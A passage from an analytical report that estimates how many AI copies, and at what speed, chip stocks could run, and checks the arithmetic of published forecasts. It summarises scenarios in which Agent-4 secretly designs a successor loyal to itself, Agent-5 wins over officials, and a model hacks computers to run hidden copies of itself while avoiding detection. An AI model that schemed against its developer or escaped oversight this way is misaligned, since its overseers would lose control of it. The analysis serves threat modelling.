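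With short contexts, the rack's 400,000 tokens per second come to about 35 billion a day. If a day of human software work takes 8 million tokens, the rack matches the output of about 4,300 people, or 43,000 if it takes 0.8 million. For the longest contexts, dividing the world's 500 million tokens per second by 48,000 racks gives about 10,000 tokens per second per rack.

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Rack output (tokens per second) | Tokens per day | Human-equivalent workers |
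|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 400,000 | 35 billion | 4,300 to 43,000 |
| 25,000 | 125,000 | 11 billion | 1,350 to 13,500 |
| 128,000 | 10,000 | 900 million | 110 to 1,100 |

This example combines output figures for Kimi K2.6 with tokens per task from GPT-5. This is tolerable because the two models have similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but models with equal scores can differ several-fold in how many tokens they generate to finish a task.

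The top row's estimate is too high for agents, because a task that takes hundreds of thousands of tokens soon fills a context of 8,000. The bottom row's is probably too low, because Epoch AI treats each request as a single exchange, so the rack has to read all 128,000 tokens afresh for every 1,000 it writes. In a long session, the rack can reuse its stored record of the earlier text, as SemiAnalysis stresses in its own tests of agent workloads. The table seems to support a range of several hundred to several thousand workers.

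The OpenAI estimate can be used to check the rack estimate. It puts 2.4 million to 24 million workers on 480,000 H100-equivalents, or 5 to 50 workers per H100-equivalent. The rack estimate is 7 to 75 in the middle row and 0.6 to 6 in the bottom row. The two calculations use different chips and models but give broadly similar results. However, both rely on METR's token counts, so both would be wrong if those counts were unrepresentative.

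By headcount alone, one rack could match or exceed the 1,000 people in RAND's top class of state operation. Its skill would depend on the model the attacker could load on it, which for most attackers means an open one. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open model was only six to seven months behind the closed models on the cyber version of its index. The skill available to a rack's owner therefore improves as new open models are released, without any new hardware.

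### What the leading developers hold

The largest workforces are at the companies that train the models. Epoch AI published estimates for five of them in September 2026, and the latest figures are for December 2025. The estimates cover all the computing power each company uses for AI work, including what it rents. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
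|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed that its computing drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted that power into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales mix, and a separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bills gave nearly the same answer, 1.64 million. The Anthropic figure depends mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI has a reason to make its competitor look small. For Google DeepMind and Meta, outsiders don't know exactly how the parent company divides its chips between frontier AI and other uses, such as ranking advertisements.

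OpenAI split its computing about evenly between running models and research in 2025, so roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents were serving users at the end of the year. The October estimate was 480,000. Most of the difference is due to growth in OpenAI's total computing, which had been increasing fourfold a year. The rest is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure.

The five companies together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* puts the amount in operation worldwide at 16 million, so more than three fifths was outside the leading developers' AI work. Much of the rest is in other parts of Google and Meta or in clouds that rent to the public. Computing power is more concentrated by country. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10%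 in China.

Chip holdings have grown since December 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a reported $6.8 billion on cloud computing in all of 2025. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple the year before. Spending doesn't track chip holdings exactly because prices change, but both companies very probably have at least twice the holdings shown in the table.

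### Growth in stocks, sales and use

Some published growth rates describe the chips sold in a period, and others describe all the chips in existence. Suppose that 10 million chips exist and that 5 million of them were sold last year. If sales grow 2.5-fold to 12.5 million this year, the stock grows 2.25-fold to 22.5 million. After a slowdown in sales, the stock can grow by a larger factor than sales do.

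*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 the rate was about sixfold, according to Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, doubled its shipments in a single quarter. In the third quarter of 2026 it shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's estimated total holding nine months earlier.

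*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) reports that the capacity of all AI chips sold to date to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The rates differ because FLOP per second is a poor measure of how well a chip runs agents. Li built a new index, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, both of which have improved a lot in recent hardware. Each unit of raw computing power in this stock could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

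Even 4.6-fold growth is less than half the tenfold growth in demand that Epoch AI estimated in May. Some of the new demand comes from AI developers. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values the researchers' use at list prices. If their use kept doubling every month, it would grow 4,000-fold in a year, which no supply of chips could support, so the trend must slow soon.

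### Carrying the 2025 estimate forward

Nobody has repeated the October 2025 calculation with current inputs, but the growth rates allow a rough update to late 2026. It needs five assumptions:

- OpenAI really did have the equivalent of 7 million workers in October 2025.
- It still uses the same share of its computing power to run models.
- Its capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, like the world's.
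- Its current models use as much computing per token as GPT-5 did.
- They also need as many tokens for an hour of human work.

The result is 32 million workers. Multiplying the ends of the interval by the same factor gives a range of 1.8 million to 1.4 billion. The true uncertainty is wider because the assumptions are uncertain too. The next table varies the assumptions one at a time.

| Change | Workers at OpenAI, late 2026 |
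|---|---|
| None | 32 million |
| Better hardware gives no gain beyond raw computing power | 18 million |
| OpenAI's computing power quadruples, as in 2024 and 2025, with the same hardware gain | 50 million |
| Current models need three times as much computing for an hour of work | 11 million |
| A model that needs a tenth of the computing can do what GPT-5 did | 320 million |

The multipliers in the last two rows are invented, but both rows could hold at once. A company's best model may be larger than GPT-5 and use more tokens per task, while a small new model does GPT-5's old jobs at a much lower price. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. A headcount for late 2026 is therefore hard to interpret without a stated skill level. An AI actor with OpenAI's chips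 might have tens of millions of workers for difficult tasks and hundreds of millions for tasks GPT-5 could already do.

More recently, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, based their estimate on hardware rather than tokens. They start from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, from 2025 to 2027, then calculate how many chips that memory would supply and how many agents each chip could run at once. With today's most capable models, the hardware could support agents working as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, it could run 1.9 billion agents at once, working as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. These figures count all the hardware produced over the three years, though some will come online late and much will be used to train models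 or do research.

Li and Bye count the hours agents work and say that the speed and quality of the work will differ from a person's. Because an agent works around the clock, each one counts as 4.2 employees on a 40-hour week. At 35 tokens per second, an agent writes 126,000 tokens in an hour. GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do an hour of human software work, so at that speed it did between about 8 and 75 minutes of a programmer's work per hour. An agent that ran ten times as fast and used the same number of tokens per task would do ten times as much work per hour.

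## How fast each copy can work

The same chips can run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. The way the chips generate text determines how many copies an operator gives up for a given gain in speed.

### Why a model writes one token at a time

A model writes its tokens one at a time, because each one becomes part of the input for the next. It calculates how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the context and repeats the calculation. But the tokens of a prompt all exist from the start, so the chips can process thousands of them in parallel.

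For each new token, the chips have to fetch the model's weights and the instance's KV cache from memory. All instances share the weights, but each has its own cache, which grows with every token. The cache holds lists of numbers, called keys and values, that the model calculated when it first processed each earlier token. Without the cache, the model would have to reprocess the whole context for each new token.

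Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data from its memory to its processors. An H100 moves about 3.3 terabytes per second. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. A single H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, but even if the weights fitted, it would need 42 milliseconds to read them for each token, so an instance could write no more than 24 tokens per second. The arithmetic for each token takes only 0.14 milliseconds, and the processors are idle for the rest of the time.

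### What batching costs

Operators fill the waiting time by serving other instances from the same read of the weights. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the simplest case, in which one chip serves instances with short contexts:

**time per token = the larger of (bytes of weights ÷ bandwidth) and (2 × weights × batch size ÷ FLOP per second)**

For Llama 3 70B on an H100, the two terms are equal at a batch size of about 300. Up to that point, each instance writes 24 tokens per second regardless of how many others are running. Beyond it, adding instances slows all of them without increasing their total output.

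Real services slow down earlier, mainly because of the KV caches. Mistral Large 2 stores 360 kilobytes for each token of context. An instance with 100,000 tokens of context therefore has a 36-gigabyte cache, and the chips reread all of it for every token the instance generates. The weights take up 244 gigabytes, so with more than about seven such instances, the chips spend more time reading caches than weights. Batching doesn't reduce the cache reads per instance, because each instance has its own cache. Erdil estimates that these reads alone cost about $6 per million tokens, at $2 an hour for an H100. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about 60 kilobytes per token, so it should be around six times cheaper to run in long contexts.

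### Why more chips stop helping

An operator can also split the weights across several chips, so that each reads only a share. The chips then have to combine their partial results before the model can continue, about four times in each of its layers. Erdil's simple model adds these exchanges to the reading time:

**time per token = layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√chips − 1) + bytes of weights ÷ (chips × bandwidth)**

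Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and the chips running it must exchange results in each one. With 26 chips, each token takes 1.6 milliseconds for reading the model's weights from memory and 2.6 for the exchanges, which allows 234 tokens per second. With 100 chips, the reading time falls to 0.4 milliseconds but the exchange time rises to 5.8, so the speed drops to about 160 tokens per second. Because adding chips eventually slows a model down, every model has a top speed on a given kind of chip, however much the operator spends.

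The full version of Erdil's model also accounts for KV caches, limited network capacity and the fixed delay in starting each exchange. The table gives its results for H100s. The economical speed is the one providers should choose, given how much customers seem to value speed.

| Model | Top speed (tokens per second) | Chips needed for one instance | Economical speed (tokens per second) | Chips and batch size | Cost per million tokens |
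|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 215 | 14 | 116 | 54 chips, 247 instances | $1.10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 122 | 48 | 61 | 8 chips, 58 instances | $1.31 |
| GPT-4 | 106 | 460 | 61 | 100 chips, 213 instances | $4.53 |

The last gains in speed are extremely expensive. At its top speed, GPT-4 would need 460 chips to serve one instance and would cost roughly $2,400 per million tokens. That is about 500 times the cost of running it economically, for less than twice the speed.

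Erdil also finds that speed falls with the square root of a model's size, so a model with four times as many weights runs about half as fast. In short contexts, doubling memory bandwidth cuts the time per token by at most 20%, because exchanges between chips take no less time. These results are theoretical, but even the simple version of the theory gave speeds within about a factor of two of those that providers offered in 2024.

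### Guessing ahead and faster chips

Speculative decoding gets around the one-token-at-a-time limit by having a small, fast model guess the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the guesses in a single pass, much as it would read a prompt, and discards everything from the first one it rejects. The method guarantees text with the same statistical properties as the large model's own. In Erdil's tests with Llama models, the large model accepted 70% to 90% of the guesses. At an 80% acceptance rate, four guesses yield about three tokens per pass. Generating the guesses also takes time, so the overall speedup is closer to twofold. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, goes from 35 tokens per second to 71 at nearly the same cost.

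Cerebras, an American chipmaker, addresses the memory problem with specialised chips, each built from a whole silicon wafer with the memory beside the processors. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) lists each chip's memory bandwidth as 21,000 terabytes per second, about 6,000 times an H100's. But each chip holds only 44 gigabytes, so the 500 gigabytes of weights in Kimi K2.6 would need at least twelve. Each chip costs $2 million to $3 million. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured Kimi K2.6 at 981 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026). That was 6.7 times as fast as the best service on graphics chips like Nvidia's and 23 times the median.

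### The trade-off in AI 2027

Dean's forecast is a supplement to AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. It includes the most explicit published calculation of how the number of copies trades off against the speed of each. Dean considers what 1,000 future chips, each with 17.8 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 720 terabytes per second, could do with a model of 10 trillion weights.

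To run as many copies as possible:

1. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 5 terabytes. Every chip holds a full set.
2. Dean reserves 1.8 terabytes for other purposes, which leaves 11 for KV caches.
3. With 20,000 tokens of context per copy, Dean calculates that this is enough for 440 copies per chip, or 440,000 in all.
4. For each token, a chip reads the weights and all the caches, 16 terabytes in total. At 720 terabytes per second it can do that 45 times a second.

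To run copies as fast as possible, Dean spreads each set of weights over ten chips and serves only ten copies from each set, for a total of 1,000 copies. Each step reads 5.3 terabytes at a combined 7,200 terabytes per second, so each copy writes about 1,350 tokens per second.

Each fast copy works 30 times as fast as a slow one, but there are only 1/440 as many fast copies. Together they generate 1.35 million tokens per second, about one fifteenth of the slow copies' 19.8 million.

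The cache calculation in the third step doesn't match the dimensions Dean gives for the model, which are 250 layers with a width of 50,000. A standard cache stores a key and a value of that width in every layer, or 25 million numbers per token. At 4 bits per number, a 20,000-token cache takes up 250 gigabytes, so 11 terabytes has room for 44 caches instead of the 440 Dean counts. His count is right only if each cache is a tenth of that size, or 25 gigabytes. The fast setting implies about the same size, since its ten caches take up 0.3 terabytes, but the forecast doesn't mention compression.

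A tenfold reduction is ordinary, however. The layers of a model look back over the context through many parallel "attention heads". In Mistral Large 2, groups of 12 heads share one set of keys and values, which makes the cache 12 times smaller, and DeepSeek-V3 needs only a sixth as much per token as Mistral. The count of 440,000 is therefore reasonable as far as memory goes. Without compression the trade-off would look quite different:

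| Setting on 1,000 chips | Copies | Tokens per second per copy | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many copies, compressed cache | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| Few copies, compressed cache | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |
| Many copies, full cache | 44,000 | 45 | 2 million |
| Few copies, full cache | 1,000 | 960 | 0.96 million |

With a full cache, the fast setting reduces total output by only about half. Compression therefore matters much more to an actor who wants a large workforce than to one who wants a small, fast team.

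Arithmetic is a bigger problem for the slow setting. Dean counts only memory reads. At 2 FLOP per weight, 440 copies each writing 45 tokens per second need about 4e17 FLOP per second from each chip. Dean rates the chip at 100 H100-equivalents, which is about the same at 4-bit precision, so it would have to run continuously at its full rated speed. Erdil assumes that chips sustain at most 70% of their rated speed, which would lower each copy's speed to 31 tokens per second. At 30%, the top of the range that Epoch AI assumes for running language models, each copy would write about 13 tokens per second.

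Dean's fast setting explicitly assumes that ten chips can exchange results with almost no delay. Each token requires 1,000 exchanges, four in each of 250 layers. Erdil puts the minimum time for one exchange between H100s at 6.8 microseconds, so the exchanges alone would take 6.8 milliseconds per token and limit the speed to about 150 tokens per second. Speculative decoding might double that. To reach 1,350 tokens per second, the chips would need much faster connections than H100s have. Cerebras' 981 tokens per second with Kimi K2.6 suggests that specialised hardware can come close, though that model is a tenth of the size of Dean's.

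An operator with 1,000 such chips could also choose a setting between the two extremes. If each group of ten chips served 100 copies instead of ten, then under Dean's assumptions 10,000 copies would each run at 960 tokens per second. That is ten times as many copies as at the fast setting, each running about 30% slower. The operator could also run most of the chips at the slow setting and keep a few groups at the fast setting for work that has to happen in sequence.

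### Speeds on sale in late 2026

At standard prices, the leading models generate roughly 50 to 60 tokens per second. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page from a company that routes requests to many models, lists OpenAI's September flagship at 47 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists Anthropic's model from the same month at 62.

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell faster versions of their models. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes its service as the same model with the same abilities, configured to run faster. For Claude Fable 5.2, the service runs at up to 2.5 times the standard speed and costs twice as much, $80 per million output tokens instead of $40 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*). OpenAI introduced a faster tier called Ultrafast in August as a limited preview on Cerebras chips. GPT-5.6 Sol reached up to 750 tokens per second there, or 14 times its standard speed, according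 to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026). By October, OpenAI was selling an Ultrafast version of GPT-6 Astra that ran on ordinary Nvidia Blackwell chips. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports that this version runs at up to eight times the standard speed and that OpenAI used its own models to speed up the software.

| Service | Tokens per second | Basis |
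|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 47 | Measured |
| Claude Fable 5.1, standard | 62 | Measured |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | About 155 | Provider's maximum of 2.5 times, applied to Fable 5.1's speed |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | About 375 | Nvidia's maximum of eight times, applied to the measured 47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast on Cerebras | 750 | Provider's maximum |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | Measured |

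If the estimate of 375 is roughly right, a flagship model on Blackwell chips now runs faster than the top speed Erdil calculated for any of the large models on H100s. Erdil's reasons for a speed limit still apply, but the limit has risen as hardware and software have improved.

Price premiums are also changing quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a 2.5-fold speed-up of Claude Opus 4.6, though a temporary discount halved that (Willison 2026). By November, the same speed-up on Fable 5.2 cost twice the normal price. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists Ultrafast for the GPT-6.2 models at three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that. These swings reflect demand and marketing more than engineering, so a premium is a poor guide to how many slow copies a fast one displaces.

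For an attacker who rents copies, the hourly bill rises with both the speed and the price per token. At 62 tokens per second, a standard copy of Fable 5.2 writes about $9 worth of text an hour. A fast copy writes 2.5 times as much at twice the price per token, so it costs about $45 an hour. At eight times the speed and six times the price, an Ultrafast copy would cost 48 times as much per hour as a standard one. Anthropic sets a separate limit on fast-mode tokens per minute, so a customer can't simply switch a large fleet of copies to the higher speed. An AI actor that controlled a developer's own chips would avoid these prices and limits, but it would still have to run fewer copies to make each one faster.

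### From tokens per second to "times human speed"

Forecasters often express serial speed as a multiple of human speed by dividing an instance's tokens per second by a person's. As with the headcounts, the result depends heavily on which human activity they choose. Dean equates 50 times human thinking speed with 500 words per second, which implies that a person thinks at 10 words per second, the same rate Davidson allows. The investment firm a16z puts speech at about 10,000 words an hour, less than a third of that rate. Some writers also confuse words with tokens. *Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) converts 10 tokens per second into 600 words per minute, but at three quarters of a word per token, the correct figure is 450.

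| Human baseline | GPT-6 Astra, standard (47) | GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast (750) | AI 2027's fast setting (1,350) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking at 10 words per second | 3.5 times | 56 times | 100 times |
| Inner speech, 380 words per minute | 5.6 times | 89 times | 160 times |
| Speaking, 10,000 words per hour | 13 times | 200 times | 365 times |
| Typing, 52 words per minute | 41 times | 650 times | 1,170 times |

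These comparisons all use the rate of producing words, but a model may need many more words than a person to do the same job. GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for software work that takes a person an hour. At 750 tokens per second, a copy writes that many in 2 to 22 minutes, so it works 2.7 to 27 times as fast as the person, rather than the 56 times implied by word rate alone. At 47 tokens per second, it takes 35 minutes to 6 hours, so in the worst case a copy that produces words 3.5 times as fast as a person takes six times as long to finish the job.

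Models differ a lot in how many tokens they need for the same work, and newer ones may need more or fewer. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* reports that the model wrote 42 million tokens to complete the firm's set of tests, while Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 110 million. At their standard speeds, a single copy of Fable would have to write continuously for about 20 days and a copy of Astra for about 10, even though Fable writes a third faster. The firm may have used different versions of the tests for the two models, so the ratio is only approximate. A developer can also make each copy finish a task sooner by reducing the tokens it needs, without changing its serial speed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that both new models do better on demanding tasks with fewer tokens than before.

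Each time an agent gets a result back from a tool, it also has to wait for the model to process the new input before the next token appears. Vercel lists that wait as 3.4 seconds for GPT-6 Astra. If the agent then writes 200 tokens at 47 per second, the step takes 7.7 seconds. Writing eight times as fast cuts the step by only about half, to 3.9 seconds, if the wait stays the same. Anthropic says that its fast mode mainly speeds up writing and does little to shorten the wait. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* found that the wait grew roughly in proportion to context length for two Claude models, and faster than that for two GPT-5.6 models.

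Faster writing does not speed up the tools an agent uses. If an hour of an agent's work consists of 40 minutes of writing and 20 minutes of running tests, writing eight times faster shortens the hour to 25 minutes, and no writing speed could bring it below 20. OpenAI's researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning. The company expects Ultrafast to let them fit several rounds into one working day, but this only works for experiments that finish within a few hours. People cause the longest delays. An intruder who needs an employee to open an email may have to wait until the next morning, whether the copy that wrote it produces 47 tokens per second or 750.

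## The numbers in published scenarios and forecasts

Anyone who writes a story about an AI workforce has to choose a number of copies and a speed before describing what the copies do. Because these numbers are assumptions, a scenario with 300,000 copies is not evidence that 300,000 copies will exist. A scenario is more useful for checking consistency. Readers can multiply the number of copies by their speed, ask whether the chips in the story could produce that much text, and compare the early chapters with what has happened since. A scenario can't show that its ending is likely, because a detailed story is less probable than any of its parts. If a plot depends on ten independent steps that each have an 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%.

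### OpenBrain's research workforce

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the world in AI. In the supplement on computing power, Dean estimates OpenBrain's workforce for each quarter of 2027. The last column here is the number of copies multiplied by their speed.

| Quarter of 2027 | OpenBrain's H100-equivalents | Share that runs research agents | Copies | Tokens per second per copy | Total tokens per second |
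|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 million | 6% | 300,000 | 230 | 69 million |
| Second | 9 million | 6% | 400,000 | 290 | 116 million |
| Third | 12 million | 6% | 500,000 | 360 | 180 million |
| Fourth | 15 million | 6% | 600,000 | 430 | 258 million |

OpenBrain limits its agents to 6% of its computing because more researchers would have too few chips for their experiments, which take up 14% of its computing at the start of the year and 35% by the end. The table therefore shows the workforce OpenBrain chooses to run. It could run about 5 million copies in early 2027 if it used all its chips for agents and the chips all worked equally well for this. Dean calls the 6% share a best guess and the calculation of copies and speeds an informed forecast, but that calculation depends on the 6% share.

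The supplement's summary instead gives about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed for the end of 2027. If a person thinks at 10 words per second, that comes to 667 million tokens per second, 2.6 times the total in the table. The table is the better source because it comes with a calculation.

The story itself uses fewer, faster copies:

- In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 at 30 times human speed. They write and test code, and by June there are 250,000.
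- In September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 take over the research at about 50 times human speed, later 60. They secretly design their successor to serve Agent-4 instead of the company.
- In November, 400,000 copies of Agent-5 start work. They win over OpenBrain's managers and then senior officials, and a year later they are directing factories and weapons programmes.

The March workforce generates 80 million tokens per second and the September workforce 200 million, close to the table's 69 million and 180 million. The story and the table therefore show different trade-offs between the number of copies and their speed, for about the same total output.

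The conversion from copies to workers is less consistent. AI 2027 equates the 200,000 copies of Agent-3 with 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, or four copies per coder. One of its footnotes gives a ratio of about eight copies per coder, which would make 25,000 coders.

In the story, Agent-3's copies make OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times as fast as before, and Agent-4's copies make them improve about 50 times as fast. Research speeds up less than the workforce grows because experiments still have to wait for chips.

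The early-2027 figures are doubtful because they need the chips to run close to their rated speed. At 2 FLOP per weight, 300,000 copies of a model with 10 trillion weights, each writing 230 tokens per second, need 1.4e21 FLOP per second. That is 86% of the rated speed of 400,000 H100-equivalents at 4-bit precision. At 30%, the most that Epoch AI assumes chips reach in practice, OpenBrain could run only about 100,000 copies at that speed. The late-2027 figures need just 26%, but they depend on the story's AI research having shrunk the average model to 2 trillion weights by then. Both sets of figures also rely on a chip that OpenBrain designs, with twice as much memory bandwidth per unit of computing power as an H100.

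### A hundred million researchers and a country of 50 million

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a much larger number in 2024. Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his book-length online essay, predicts about 100 million automated AI researchers by around 2027. The calculation fits in a footnote:

1. AI developers will have tens of millions of A100-equivalents. The A100 is the H100's predecessor and has about a third of its computing power. The later steps imply about 30 million.
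2. An hour on one such chip costs $1, and $1 buys about 33,000 tokens from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The chips can therefore produce about a trillion tokens an hour.
3. A person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. Division gives just under 200 million human equivalents.
4. Half the chips are set aside for experiments, which leaves about 100 million.

One hundred tokens a minute is 75 words a minute, about a fifth of Steinhardt's rate and an eighth of Dean's. At Dean's rate, the result would be 12.5 million. The second step errs in the other direction because it treats the price to customers as the cost of running the model. GPT-4 Turbo was priced at $30 per million tokens, while Erdil calculated that a provider could run GPT-4 for about $4.50.

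Aschenbrenner adds that the same chips could instead run 1 million copies at around 100 times human speed. He borrows a rule from *What will GPT-2030 look like*, in which k³ copies can be exchanged for one copy that is k² times as fast. With k at 5, 125 copies that each work at five times human speed become one copy at 125 times human speed. He applies this to all 100 million, but that figure is in human equivalents, so a copy that works at five times human speed already counts as five. His estimate therefore counts speed twice. The 100 million human equivalents are only 20 million copies, which the rule turns into 160,000 fast ones.

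In Aschenbrenner's essay, automated researchers compress a decade of progress in AI algorithms into a year or less. He considers it conservative to assume that a million times more research effort would speed up progress tenfold. His footnote shows only that the numbers are plausible, and he says that their exact values matter little "beyond a simple plausibility demonstration".

In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defined "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, whose developer could run millions of instances with the computing power used to train it. Each instance would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, either on its own task or together with the others. Amodei gives no calculation for these figures. His *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) repeats the definition and says the number of instances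 matches the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027.

In the 2026 essay, Amodei also asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. The country can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He then asks what a national security adviser should worry about. Amodei doesn't derive the 50 million from chips or tokens, and he warns that nothing in the essay is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". The number is part of a thought experiment, so it would be a mistake to cite it in a threat model as a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive.

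### Shared learning and stolen chips

Steinhardt's forecast for 2030 is the only one of these with explicit ranges. It starts from the 1.8 million years of work that a developer's training compute could produce. If training takes less than 1.2 years, the same chips can run at least 1.5 million copies at human speed.

*What will GPT-2030 look like* also says that copies running at five times human speed could finish the 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. Doing that much work in 2.4 months would take about 40 million people working normal hours. But finishing that quickly requires six times as many chips as running the 1.5 million copies, unless training took only 2.4 months. With only the chips for the 1.5 million copies, the work would take more than a year.

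Steinhardt, crediting the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, argues that copies of a model can pool what they learn. The copies have the same weights, so a change that improves one can improve them all. Each copy calculates how its weights should change based on its recent experience, and a central server averages these changes and sends the result back to every copy. If a million copies learn in parallel for a day, each gets the benefit of more than 2,500 years of experience. Human organisations share lessons too, but their members have to read, remember and practise them.

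An actor can build what its copies learn into their weights only if it can retrain the model. A criminal who rents copies can pass notes between them but can't change their weights. Someone who steals the weights could retrain the model, but would need chips for training as well as for running the copies. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has the weights and the chips, and it updates Agent-2's weights every day.

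Steinhardt lists three limits on this workforce. Its skills would be uneven, experiments would take time and money, and a copy could work for only several human-equivalent days before it needed outside feedback. At five times human speed, somebody would have to check on it every few hours.

Steinhardt later used the forecast in short stories about catastrophes, one of which has much smaller numbers. In that story, a model with a drive to collect information breaks into other people's computers and runs thousands of copies of itself. Steinhardt assumed that one copy would need 4e14 FLOP per second, so about 1,000 H100s could run 2,500 copies, which would do about 50 years of thinking in a week. Those chips were under 30% of the number that CoreWeave, a cloud company, was known to have.

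The model in the story doesn't seize its own developer's data centre, where it could run millions of copies, because Steinhardt thought the safeguards there would make it hard to avoid detection. Engineers he consulted expected a network of hijacked home computers to be about 1,000 times less efficient than specialised chips and to take a second or more per token. Such a network would run two or three copies with the same raw computing power that specialised chips would need to run 2,500. Steinhardt estimated a 3% to 20% chance that something like each of his stories would be possible.

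### Why the headcounts differ so much

Aschenbrenner's figure of 100 million is more than 300 times the 300,000 copies in AI 2027, but most of the difference disappears when both are expressed in tokens. The last column of the next table divides each total output by the same human rate of 10 words, or 13.3 tokens, per second. Amodei gives no token rate, so his rows use that rate too, and they count his "millions" of instances as 1 million.

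| Forecast | Published headcount | Speed of each | Total tokens per second | Workers at 10 words per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What will GPT-2030 look like* | 1.5 million | Human (8.4 tokens per second) | 13 million | 950,000 |
| AI 2027, early 2027 | 300,000 | 230 tokens per second | 69 million | 5.2 million |
| AI 2027, late 2027 | 600,000 | 430 tokens per second | 258 million | 19 million |
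| Situational Awareness | 100 million | Human (1.7 tokens per second) | 167 million | 12.5 million |
| Amodei, definition | 1 million | 10 to 100 times human | 133 million to 1.3 billion | 10 to 100 million |
| Amodei, imagined country | 50 million | 10 times human | 6.7 billion | 500 million |

Aschenbrenner's researchers together generate only 2.4 times as many tokens as OpenBrain's agents do in early 2027, and fewer than OpenBrain's agents do by the end of that year. The rest of the gap in headcount comes from different definitions of a worker. One OpenBrain agent, at 230 tokens per second, would count as 138 of Aschenbrenner's researchers.

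The estimates also depend on the share of computing power given to the AI workforce. Aschenbrenner gives his automated researchers about 5 million H100-equivalents, half of a very large stock of chips, while OpenBrain gives its agents 400,000. Aschenbrenner's workforce has over 12 times the chips but produces only 2.4 times the text, because his price-based conversion yields about 33 tokens per second from each H100-equivalent, while Dean's hardware calculation yields about 170.

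Model size is the third reason, and the hardest to check. OpenAI's estimated 19 trillion tokens a day in October 2025 is about 220 million per second. That is more than OpenBrain's agents generate in the third quarter of 2027, and more than Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers would. OpenAI could generate that many with 480,000 H100-equivalents because GPT-5 probably uses only 50 billion to 300 billion weights per token, compared with 10 trillion for Agent-3. The token counts in these forecasts were achievable two years early, but with a much less capable model.

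A forecast in tokens doesn't measure how much work each token does. If Aschenbrenner's AI researchers needed as many tokens per task as GPT-5 did on software work, they would do the work of 600,000 to 6 million people at any moment instead of 100 million.

### The forecasts' inputs compared with events

The hardware assumptions in AI 2027 have held up well. The next table compares them with estimates for OpenAI, which Dean treats as the leading company for illustration, and for the world.

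| Input | AI 2027 and its supplement | Current estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 16 million |
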